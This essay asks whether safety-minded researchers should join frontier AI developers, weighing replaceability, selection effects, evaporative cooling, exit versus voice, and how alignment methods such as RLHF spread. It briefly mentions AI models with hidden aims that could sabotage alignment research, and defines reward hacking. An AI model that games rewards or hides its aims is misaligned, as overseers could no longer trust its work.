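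Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she declines the job, the charity will hire the next candidate, who would save nine. Her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she declines it, is therefore one life a week.

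In the earlier notation, where E is the value of what she does instead, and leaving harm aside, declining changes the outcome by

A′ − A + E

which for Sophie is 9 − 10 + E. If she can save more than one life a week in some other way, she should decline. MacAskill thinks she can, by taking a well-paid job and giving much of her salary away, because whoever replaced her in that job would probably donate little.

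MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie doesn't become an engineer at a petrochemical company, somebody else will, so she makes climate change worse only if she would cause more emissions than her replacement. An engineer who makes AI more capable could offer the same excuse. (Whether the excuse is morally good enough is a separate question, which the philosopher Bernard Williams raised with his story of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research.)

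80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that MacAskill co-founded, apologized in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect is typically near zero. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the top candidate may be much better than the second. Even if replacement halves the effect of someone in a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still large.

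### The chain of vacancies

When one person declines a job, the person who takes it instead usually leaves another job, which somebody else then fills. Todd (2012) calls this the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* and criticizes the "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with her immediate replacement.

Suppose a researcher turns down a job at a frontier developer and quits alignment research. The developer hires someone from an independent evaluator, an organization that tests models for dangerous behavior. The evaluator then hires someone from a university, and the university doesn't fill the vacancy.

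| Post | Work done if she accepts | Work done if she quits the field |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 10 | 8 |
| Independent evaluator | 7 | 6 |
| University | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 14 |

The Simple Analysis puts the loss at 2 units, but the field loses 7, because moving people into jobs where they do more makes up for only 3 of her 10 units. If the university instead recruited a physicist who was new to alignment and did 3 units of work, the loss would shrink to 4. So how much the field loses when someone quits depends heavily on whether somebody new enters it at the end of the chain.

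Refusing only the developer can result in much less lost work. If she takes the vacancy at the evaluator and does 9 units of work there, the person at the university stays in their job and the total is 8 + 9 + 4 = 21, the same as if she had accepted the developer's offer.

### How much employment falls

Elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when a price changes by 1 percent. In a labor market, the price is the wage. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* cites an estimate of 1.4 for the supply of teachers to an individual school in Norway. If a school there raised its pay by 10 percent, it could expect about 14 percent more people to be willing to teach at it.

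Let e_s be the elasticity of supply and e_d the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers cut jobs when the wage rises by 1 percent. Suppose 1,000 people do a certain job, e_d is 1 and e_s is 2. When one of them withdraws, employers are a worker short and bid up the wage. A rise of 1 percent would eliminate 10 jobs and attract 20 workers, enough to close a gap of 30. Closing a gap of one takes a thirtieth of that rise, which eliminates a third of a job and attracts two-thirds of a worker. Employment therefore falls by

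e_d / (e_d + e_s) = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3

of a worker. Nobody employs a third of a person, but if many people withdrew, about one job would disappear for every three of them.

How much the workforce shrinks when one person declines a job varies a lot between occupations. 80,000 Hours' economic analysis puts the loss at close to zero workers where a licensing body fixes the number of places, below half a worker in banking and consulting, where people can easily move to other industries, and close to one worker in highly specialized jobs. These figures are mostly informed guesses, because economists have measured few of the relevant elasticities for individual industries.

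Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire everyone who is good enough. If a qualified applicant declines, such a firm has one fewer employee, as if the elasticity of demand for labor, e_d, were infinite. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that firms probably lower their standard gradually when fewer people enter an industry, and that the weaker candidates they then accept make up for part of the loss.

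The same formula shows how the argument for taking part could be right. The elasticities below are invented.

| | e_d | e_s | Fall in employment when one person withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful engineers | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Scarce alignment specialists | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Fixed number of posts, all filled | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Employer takes everyone good enough | Infinite | 2 | 1 |

Suppose ten engineers and ten alignment specialists boycotted a developer, with the elasticities in the first two rows. The developer would end up two engineers and eight specialists short, so it would build nearly as fast as before but do much less alignment work. A boycott by engineers alone would at least avoid this imbalance.

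But frontier developers may be short of engineers too. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) takes their high salaries and fast hiring as a sign that a lack of talent limits them. A shortage of specialists also doesn't guarantee that a developer will have one fewer when someone declines. If its managers have budgeted for 40 alignment researchers and can fill all 40 posts, one person's refusal affects only how good the fortieth hire is.

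### How scarce alignment researchers are

According to one count of staff at AI safety organizations, there were about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The 600 included 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The count is rough and probably too low. A member of one university group commented that his group had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and that the count left out many people in China and in ordinary computer science departments.

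Even several times that number would be small compared with the industry. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. It also quotes the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's remark that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error" next to the money for making systems more powerful.

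Although the field is small, MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, received 2,203 applications for the summer of 2026 and made 126 offers, or about one for every 17 applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that the program also waitlisted 63 people whom mentors had ranked. If a fellow declines, MATS can offer the place to someone a mentor already wanted. Replacement at this level must therefore be nearly complete, and the same may have been true of AICRAFT's two-week trials.

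The claim that nobody will replace a person who declines is much more convincing for a senior researcher than for a beginner. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so the program probably can't grow much without recruiting more mentors. When an experienced researcher leaves the field, it may lose a training place as well as her own work. The 80,000 Hours career guide also describes safety jobs at frontier developers as hard to fill, because they can require years of experience and a thorough understanding of the risks.

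Growth in the field also reduces the effect of one person leaving. In the 2025 count, the number of technical researchers was rising by 21 percent a year, or about 126 people. At that rate, one departure sets the headcount back by roughly three days. It could set the research back by much longer if few others knew how to do that person's work.

AI systems that do research are a new kind of replacement for researchers. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to them. As they improve, someone who mainly runs experiments becomes easier to replace, but someone who chooses the experiments may become harder to replace for a while. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of work a year alone, and 100 when she directs a team of AI agents. If her replacement would choose projects 5 percent less well, her absence used to reduce output by half a unit a year and now reduces it by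 5. Her advantage over the replacement disappears once AI chooses projects as well as she does.

When a developer gives alignment work to an AI system, somebody has to check that system's own alignment. A model with hidden aims might do flawed research on how to detect such aims. People are therefore likely to remain hardest to replace in checking the AI's work and easiest to replace in programming, where mistakes are usually easier to notice.

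The change may also limit how long insiders can have influence. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier developers that their influence "may disappear soon". That is a reason to use their influence promptly, though not necessarily by staying. One of the piece's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project.

### One researcher's choice

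Suppose an experienced researcher has offers from a frontier developer and an independent evaluator, and is also thinking of leaving the field. The figures are again invented, and are in units of alignment work that improves the systems people use. To keep the example short, every replacement comes from outside alignment research, so no other alignment post loses anyone.

At the developer she would do 10 units of good, and her replacement 7. She would also do 2 units of harm by making the company's models more capable, and her replacement, who is slightly less productive, 1.5. Her effect there is

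(10 − 7) − (2 − 1.5) = 2.5

At the evaluator she would do 8 units of good. The evaluator pays less than the developer and has fewer good applicants, so her replacement would do only 4, and her effect is 8 − 4 = 4. Leaving for unrelated work is the baseline for the other two options, so her effect on alignment if she does that is zero by definition.

| What changes | Developer | Evaluator | Leaving | Best choice |
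|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | Evaluator |
| The developer would leave its post empty | 8 | 4 | 0 | Developer |
| The evaluator's next candidate would do 7 units | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | Developer |
| The developer moves her to product work: 3 units of good, 5 of harm | −7.5 | 4 | 0 | Evaluator |
| She could do 5 units of good by working on legislation | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | Leaving |
| She would do 6 units at the developer and 3 at the evaluator | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | Leaving |

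If the developer is sure to fill its post without her, the evaluator is the better choice. She would do more alignment work at the developer, but the evaluator would lose more if she declined. A chance of about 27 percent that the developer's post would stay empty is enough to make the developer the better choice. She can ask both employers what they would do if she declined, although they have an obvious reason to flatter her.

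In the last row, she is worse at both jobs than the people who would replace her. That should be uncommon, since employers try to offer jobs to the best candidate. But as 80,000 Hours argues, a job offer is therefore evidence that she would do the work better than the next person, and so do more harm if the job is harmful.

### "Better me than someone else"

The post that opened the 2025 online debate over jobs at AI companies advised software engineers never to work for a frontier developer. Its author considered the reply that somebody else will take the job anyway, and that a safety-minded person is better than a typical engineer. According to the author, this reply assumes that the safety-minded engineer won't advance capabilities more than her replacement would, will make the systems noticeably safer, and couldn't do more good elsewhere.

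The author granted that the first claim might be true, but didn't want humanity's future to depend on an employee not being too good at her job. The author was more doubtful of the second. Companies press alignment researchers to serve the next product, and a newcomer has little power to steer a company against its financial incentives. She might hope to blow the whistle in an emergency, but companies are likely to share the most sensitive information only with senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and outsiders may not recognize the evidence as alarming.

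If this is right, she has little effect even if her replacement would be much less careful, because a careful person can't do anything more useful in the job. In the example, her 10 units of good and her replacement's 7 would both shrink toward zero, while the harm would remain.

On the third assumption, the author thought many policymakers were privately worried and the public largely supported regulation. Anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier developer could also do good research elsewhere, such as at METR or Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

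One commenter argued that the companies' bleak prospects and need for alignment expertise were reasons to join them. The author replied that if outsiders produced a reliable method, the companies' other engineers could probably apply it. The author added that a company in a race would soon stop listening to alignment researchers who advised against training the next model. Another commenter complained that the advice depends on the controversial belief that developers will fail at alignment while nonprofits can succeed.

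This complaint is fair. The author also credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a careful employee has nothing useful to do there. The case for working outside the developers is stronger when it rests on the third assumption. A researcher can accept that alignment jobs at developers do some good and still find, as in the first row of the table, that she would do more good at an evaluator.

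*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the opposite decision by someone who shares many of these fears. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years at a large funder of AI safety work, joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He believes the technology has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he based his decision instead on whether his own work there would do good. Much of his uncertainty was about what else he could have done.

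Carlsmith acknowledged that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent. Each such hire can set off a chain of vacancies that leaves an evaluator or university group weaker. He also accepted a conflict of interest, at least for now, because part of his pay is in company shares that would probably lose value if Anthropic left the AI race for safety reasons. A commenter under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* estimated that the company offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Pay like that could gradually weaken the caution that made someone a better choice than whoever would have taken the job instead.

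The advice from 80,000 Hours depends on the job. Its guide recommends considering AI safety research, some work on governance and company safety policies, and information security. The organization guesses that information security work is useful even at an irresponsible company because it makes powerful models harder to steal. The guide advises against jobs that mainly help a company succeed or speed up powerful AI, including sales, fundraising and research on larger models, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders.

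The 80,000 Hours guide has become more cautious. In the original June 2023 version, 80,000 Hours thought that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. The August 2024 revision followed a year in which OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman but failed to keep him out, and several of the company's senior safety researchers quit, complaining of too little support.

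When Koehler (2024) posted the revision to an online forum, one reader quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks it is reasonable to do genuine safety work at an AI developer but indefensible to build more capable models there for the sake of one's career. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, suggested asking how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety, because almost any good safety work would fail a stricter test.

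The guide recommends that people who do join keep friends and savings outside the company, check regularly whether the job still does good, and be ready to quit. It mentions reports of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. In the example, such a switch turned a gain of 2.5 units into a loss of 7.5.

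## Who is left when the cautious opt out

When a cautious person turns down a job at an AI developer, the person hired instead may be just as competent but less worried about the risks. If many cautious people turn the developer down, its staff will be less cautious on average. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's make-up caused by who chooses to join, stay or leave.

Suppose 100 people are candidates for jobs at a developer, and 40 of them care strongly about safety. If 20 of those 40 decline, 20 of the remaining 80 care, so the share falls from 40 to 25 percent. In general, if a share c of the candidates care and a fraction q of these decline, the share among the rest is

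c × (1 − q) / (1 − c × q)

If 36 of the 40 declined, it would be about 6 percent.

How much this matters depends on how the developer makes decisions. Suppose it picks five employees at random to judge whether a model is ready for release. If one objection can stop the release, the fall from 40 to 25 percent does limited damage, because the chance that at least one of the five cares strongly only drops from 92 to 76 percent. If it takes a majority to stop the release, the chance that most of the five care strongly drops from 32 to 10 percent.

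### Evaporative cooling

One departure can also cause others. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes the idea from a method of cooling gases in which physicists trap atoms behind an energy barrier that only the fastest can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so the rest get colder. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar happens to a cult after a failed prophecy. The most skeptical members, who had been restraining the others, leave first. This makes the average member more fanatical even before anyone changes their mind. The remaining members then hear fewer objections and may push one another further.

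Take a team of ten whose concern about safety, on a scale from 1 to 10, is 9, 9, 9, 8, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 5. Each person stays as long as their concern is no more than 4 points above the team's average, so at first nobody leaves. Then one of the people at 9 leaves because her husband has found work abroad.

| Who leaves | Average concern of those left |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0 |
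| One 9, for family reasons | 4.6 |
| The other two 9s, now 4.4 points above the average | 3.3 |
| The 8, now 4.7 points above it | 2.5 |

The first departure lowers the average by less than half a point, but the chain of departures it starts cuts the average in half. If everyone could put up with a gap of 5 points, only she would leave. This fits Yudkowsky's advice that groups tolerate dissenters well past the point where throwing them out seems justified. He added that one articulate person who disagrees with everything makes milder disagreement look reasonable.

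The evidence in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* is anecdotal. After a scandal split Ayn Rand's followers, those who stayed with her were reportedly more fanatical than the group had been before. On a mailing list for transhumanists, a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left, and the list moved to the left. In both cases, the people who stayed may also have changed their minds. This is how cults are usually explained: members who have given up a lot for a belief can't bear to admit that it was wrong. The essay also mentions an advantage of like-minded groups. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that a science makes real technical progress only once its members stop explaining themselves to outsiders. A developer that has lost its doubters might therefore build faster, which is the opposite of what most refusers want.

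### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organization does can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even after trucks began to take their customers. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave.

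*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model of polluting companies. Each company does harm h, which it can prevent by spending d, and everybody knows both figures. Some people give a little weight to the welfare of strangers. They can exit by selling their shares or boycotting the product, or use their voice by voting as shareholders on whether the company should clean up.

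Selling and boycotting work poorly because they lower the price, which attracts buyers who don't care. If a share v of consumers boycott an industry of N polluting companies, the number that clean up is

v × N − (d / t) × v × (1 − v)

where t measures how far the product's price has to fall before people buy more of it. With 100 companies and d / t equal to 50, a boycott by 10 percent of consumers cleans up 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 companies.

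Voting works much better than selling shares in protest. In an example based on DuPont, a cleanup costs $19 million and prevents $350 million of harm. A small shareholder who would lose 19 cents will vote for the cleanup if she values a $331 million gain to other people at more than 19 cents. But nobody will sell in protest unless some investors value a stranger's dollar at 4 cents or more. So a vote produces the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly about other people. If most don't care at all, a vote achieves nothing and selling may do better.

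The result depends on a binding vote in which each shareholder votes as if deciding the matter alone. Employees have no such vote. Broccardo and her coauthors mention that workers can complain, but leave this out of the model. Even with votes, many employees at frontier developers would be poor judges. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, explains that small shareholders with varied investments have the best incentives, while a manager with stock options bears too much of the cost of a cleanup. An engineer with most of her savings in her employer's shares is in the same position as the manager.

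The parallel is closer for exit. Broccardo and colleagues expect a labor boycott to work much like a consumer boycott, with polluting companies paying more and workers who don't mind the pollution taking the money. They think a boycott would achieve more when the workers are scarce and highly qualified. If one employer dominates the market and enough workers refuse, that employer may even clean up at no cost to the workers. This gives scarce alignment researchers more power than an investor who sells her shares, provided that they refuse together and say what would bring them back, rather than each refusing quietly.

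A joint threat to quit can be powerful. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and within days he was chief executive again. Protests without such a threat have achieved less. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting Anthropic against the Department of War. According to the letter, as quoted in Reece (2026), they wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity" because pressure on each company would work only if staff didn't know where the others stood. Kalinowski and Turner later resigned because their employers had made agreements with the Pentagon anyway.

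Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that exit is better than voting at changing people's minds, because every well-known person who leaves makes the news, while a vote is reported twice at most, though the model leaves out this advantage. To have this effect, the people who leave have to be free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after they became public.

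### Who takes work that others avoid

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested the selection effect directly. They first gave 240 students in Zurich a game in which lying earned them money and could reduce a donation for malaria treatment. About a quarter lied for gain at least once. The researchers then put all the students into small labor markets, where each named a wage and automated firms hired those who asked for the least. Each job was to recommend one of ten options to a stranger. Workers in the neutral markets gave an honest recommendation, while those in the other markets had to recommend the one option that paid the stranger nothing and took a malaria treatment away from a child, and call it the best.

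Honest participants offered to do the dishonest job 62 percent of the time, and liars 91 percent. Liars were 27 percentage points more likely to have work in a given round. In the neutral markets, the two groups behaved alike. Honest people made up 72.5 percent of the sample, and at these employment rates they would make up about 63 percent of those doing the dishonest job. The dishonest job also paid nearly twice the neutral wage, about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round, so the refusals made it more profitable for those who took it.

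Honest participants in this experiment could do some good by refusing, because a firm that hired nobody gave no bad advice. Schneider and colleagues removed that possibility in a second experiment with 354 people. Every round had four unpleasant jobs, and computer workers took any that people refused. Each worker had to spread a false statement about gun violence and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Human workers could pay 0.20 francs to reduce the amount moved from 0.60 francs to 0.40, which the computer workers never did.

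In this experiment the work went ahead no matter who refused, as premise 1 of the argument for taking part assumes. Someone who cared only about results would have taken the job and paid to reduce the harm. Yet honest participants offered to work 79 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for liars, and asked for more money. In a third group, whose job moved money toward the gun-safety charity, honest participants and liars behaved alike. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to avoid personally doing work they object to. This is good evidence that a job's bad reputation can drive away the people who would do it most carefully, even when their refusal protects nobody.

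Across the experiment's harmful and beneficial jobs, honest workers paid for the better outcome in 40 percent of cases, and liars in 16 percent. At those rates, workers would have reduced the harm about 27 percent of the time if the harmful jobs had gone to a random sample of participants. With the actual mix, the figure is about 25 percent. The selection effect therefore appears to lower that rate by roughly 2 percentage points.

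The selection effect was smaller than an unexpected effect of the job itself. People in the harmful job paid for the better outcome 17 percentage points more often than people in the beneficial one. Schneider and colleagues cautiously suggest that higher wages may have made them more generous, and that some may have wanted to make up for taking the job. The same may not happen at a frontier AI developer, but a less scrupulous workforce won't necessarily behave as badly as its make-up suggests.

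Outside the laboratory, the same study compared Swiss wages with how immoral people considered each industry. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 percent more, after adjusting for experience, nationality, managerial duties and other differences. Unmeasured differences between industries could explain part of this. High pay at frontier developers is even weaker evidence of a bad reputation, since they also pay for rare skills.

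People can sort themselves into jobs by their attitude to risk as well as by their morals. In Carpenter and his coauthors' experimental labor markets, riskier firms had to pay more, and workers who could move between firms sorted themselves by how much risk they would accept. An AI developer could similarly end up with staff who care about other people as much as anyone does but are more willing to accept a 10 percent chance of disaster.

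### OpenAI after 2024

The best-known departures of cautious staff from a frontier developer were at OpenAI. In July 2023, the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work, left in August. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in the spring, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of future powerful systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for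 powerful AI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team too.

The departures from OpenAI look like evaporative cooling, in which each person leaves partly because the last one did, but their sequence alone doesn't prove it. The people who left had all seen the same events, including the board's failed attempt to remove Altman and the dispute over computing power, and might have left for those reasons even if their colleagues had stayed.

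The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI kept publishing alignment research, including work on teaching models to reason about safety rules and on checking their written reasoning for signs of cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, called racing toward self-improving AI risky and favored binding rules that might slow every company down. But Anthropic's staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. That fits the idea that the most worried people had moved to Anthropic, though the two companies may have differed from the start.

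Many of them changed employers rather than leave the field. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which, according to Global News, former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 to take a more safety-centered approach. Some people go the other way, including the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic for OpenAI, according to VKTR. Moves like these don't change how many cautious people work in AI, but they can concentrate them at one developer. If two developers of equal size each have 40 percent cautious staff, and a quarter of the cautious staff at one swap jobs with less cautious staff at the other, the shares become 30 and 50 percent. If the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is, that swap makes the world less safe.

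### Who says yes

The process that leads cautious people to leave also determines what the people who join believe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the unilateralist's curse affects even people with purely good motives, because the most optimistic of them is the one who acts. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is whoever valued the item most and so may well have paid too much.

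Founding an AI company fits the description closely, since one optimistic group with money is enough. Taking a job there is different, because one more employee rarely decides whether the company exists. But optimists are more likely to join, and this affects what the staff believe. Suppose each employee at a developer does 1 unit of harm, and everyone who considers a job there estimates its value with a typical error of 2 units, so the estimates follow a bell curve around −1. People join if their estimate is above zero.

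| Group | Share of candidates | Average estimate of the work's value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who considers a job | 100% | −1.0 |
| Those who join | 31% | +1.3 |
| Those who decline | 69% | −2.0 |

Every employee then believes the work does good, though it does harm. None of them is selfish or careless. Their agreement is poor evidence that they are right, because anyone who disagreed would have turned down the job. The people who refused are wrong too, since they think the work is twice as harmful as it is. A candidate can correct for this by asking what equally well-informed people who disagree with her concluded, and moving her own estimate toward theirs.

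The 2016 paper recommends a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone against the judgment of the rest. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without general consent have often done good, and notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. It's also unclear how to apply the principle to jobs at AI companies, since an engineer's future colleagues will tell her to join and a group campaigning for a pause will tell her not to.

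Social pressure can make cautious people even more likely to opt out. In the debate over *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023), one participant said that anyone who built more capable AI without a very good reason should lose standing in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Such a penalty deters only people who care about their standing in the movement, and they are more likely than most engineers to worry about AI risk. Eevee wanted capabilities teams, as long as they exist, to include engineers who worry about safety. The same participant replied that a developer can attract idealists by calling a job "AI safety" and then have them work on products. If so, a developer could employ many worried people without becoming any more careful.

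### What the job does to people

The views of a frontier developer's staff may depend on how the job changes people as well as on who joins. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has argued that nobody should work for such a company because it will change them more than they change it. One reader of her argument noted that most people think they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

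A simple model shows how a lone newcomer's concern fades in a less concerned group. She starts with a concern of 10, and her 99 colleagues start at 3. Every month, each of the 100 moves 5 percent of the way toward the group's average, which is 3.07. She falls to 6.8 after a year and 4.2 after three years, while her colleagues never rise above 3.07. She eventually loses 6.93 points, and her colleagues gain the same total, but spread over 99 people it comes to only 0.07 each. If 20 of the 100 were newcomers like her, the average would be 4.4. They would keep more of their concern, and their 80 colleagues would eventually gain 1.4 points each.

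The model relies on averaging, but in a real company one good experiment can change many minds, and a person who writes the safety policy has more influence than one who tests the billing software. The model also leaves out friends and family outside the company. Still, it explains why the argument for taking part is weaker for someone who joins alone in a junior post than for a group that joins together.

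*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes from the inside how working at Anthropic influences what altruistic people believe. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the late summer of 2026, partly because Zarkesh doubted that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh believes that the company selects for altruistic people, and blames its problems on the reasoning they come to accept there. They reason that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead is good, even if that means compromising on safety. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually considered it desirable to push toward AI that improves itself.

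This reasoning only works if the rivals are worse. Zarkesh therefore thinks that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of them, especially of OpenAI and Altman, and that its employees do too, because thinking better of a competitor means thinking worse of their own work. Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish figures on how well its base models predict text, which companies normally keep secret. Zarkesh considers this a real gesture of good faith toward a joint slowdown, but acknowledges that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from limits based on such figures. Zarkesh fears that people at Anthropic will find good arguments against any such limits and be unable to tell whether they believe them for competitive reasons.

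If Zarkesh is right, filling a developer with people who care about safety doesn't guarantee caution, because their concern can become a reason to race. That weakens the case for cautious people joining to improve the mix of staff. Still, this is one person's account, and that person chose to leave. Zarkesh became much surer of these doubts during three months and hundreds of conversations outside Anthropic, many of them with people in AI safety and the media, who may have influenced Zarkesh as much as colleagues had before. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. Anthropic would be unlikely to make these sacrifices if it had abandoned all caution.

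Others noticed the pressure but didn't draw the same conclusion about rivals. When Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Hirschman described how loyalty can weaken dissent. Most of President Johnson's officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in office, and the administration learned to treat them as its official doubters, whose objections were predictable and so easy to discount. Hirschman also saw that the more dangerous an organization's course becomes, the more its doubters may feel they must stay.

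Some people who stay remain concerned. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, agreed that he and others worried about this. He put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Carlsmith gave a similar figure when he joined. These statements count against the idea that working at an AI company makes people forget the danger, but they don't show that the worry affects what anyone does. One participant in the 2023 debate recalled meeting a developer at Anthropic who put the chance of doom at 50 percent, worked on capabilities, and seemed to have given safety little thought.

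### Separating selection from influence

Suppose 20 worried people are deciding whether to join a developer. If they decline, the developer fills the posts from a pool in which one person in ten is worried, and gets 2 worried employees. If they join and 15 percent of those still worried lose their concern each year, about 10 are still worried after four years. At 5 percent a year, about 16 are. At either rate, the developer has more worried employees than if they had declined. But at the higher rate, about half of the 20 have lost a concern they might have kept at a university or an evaluator. Whether joining does more good than declining depends on the rate, how much a worried employee can do inside the developer, and what she would have done elsewhere.

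Nobody has measured the rate. A developer could do so by asking everyone it offers a job how dangerous they think its work is, then asking again each year, whether or not they accepted. The initial difference between those who accept and those who decline is due to selection, and any later widening is at least partly due to influence. If those who accept initially rate the danger at 5 out of 10 and those who decline rate it at 7, the gap is 2 points. If the ratings are 3 and 7 two years later, the gap has grown to 4, and influence could account for as much of it as selection. The survey would have to follow people who quit, because otherwise the departure of the most worried employees would look like a change of mind among those who stayed. It should also ask the people who declined where they went, because a job at a campaign group can change someone's views too.

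Beliefs are only part of what matters, as the developer with the 50 percent estimate shows. To find out whether worried employees make a difference, a company could assign them at random to some of its release reviews and record how often each panel finds a fault, delays a launch or gets a change made. Outsiders can run a cruder test on the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names. In a year or two, they could count how many signatories still work at the same company, compare that with ordinary turnover, and check whether those who remain are working on safety or on the next model.

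## Whether alignment research reaches the systems that get built

A developer can employ many people worried about safety and still release an unsafe model if it doesn't use what they learn. The argument for taking part therefore requires that alignment work changes the finished systems (premise 2) and that those systems turn out worse when particular researchers stay away (premise 3). There is good evidence for premise 2, because several methods can be traced from the papers that introduced them to other companies' models. It is much harder to show that those models would have been worse without those particular researchers.

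### How methods spread

RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences, is one of the clearest examples of alignment work changing a finished system. It goes back to a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Early in 2022, OpenAI applied the method to a language model, InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

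Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, and DeepMind followed in September. Both companies employed people who had worked on the 2017 paper. Meta, which employed none of them, described the method in its July 2023 report on Llama 2, which used more than a million human comparisons and separate scoring models for helpfulness and safety. Alibaba's report on its Qwen models came two months later. The companies that employed an inventor of the method therefore took months, while the others took about a year and a half. This suggests that methods spread faster through people than through papers, although Anthropic and DeepMind were also unusually interested in alignment from the start.

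Anthropic published constitutional AI in December 2022. In this method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and then an AI system, instead of a person, judges which of two answers follows the principles better. Two years later, DeepSeek's report on its V3 model named constitutional AI as its approach for questions whose answers a program can't check, with V3's own votes as feedback. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described something similar for Kimi K2, which grades its own answers against written criteria. Some of these criteria are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

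DeepSeek used the procedure but not Anthropic's principles, and its models still avoid subjects that Chinese censors forbid. A developer can therefore use a method in a finished system without adopting the values its inventors had in mind.

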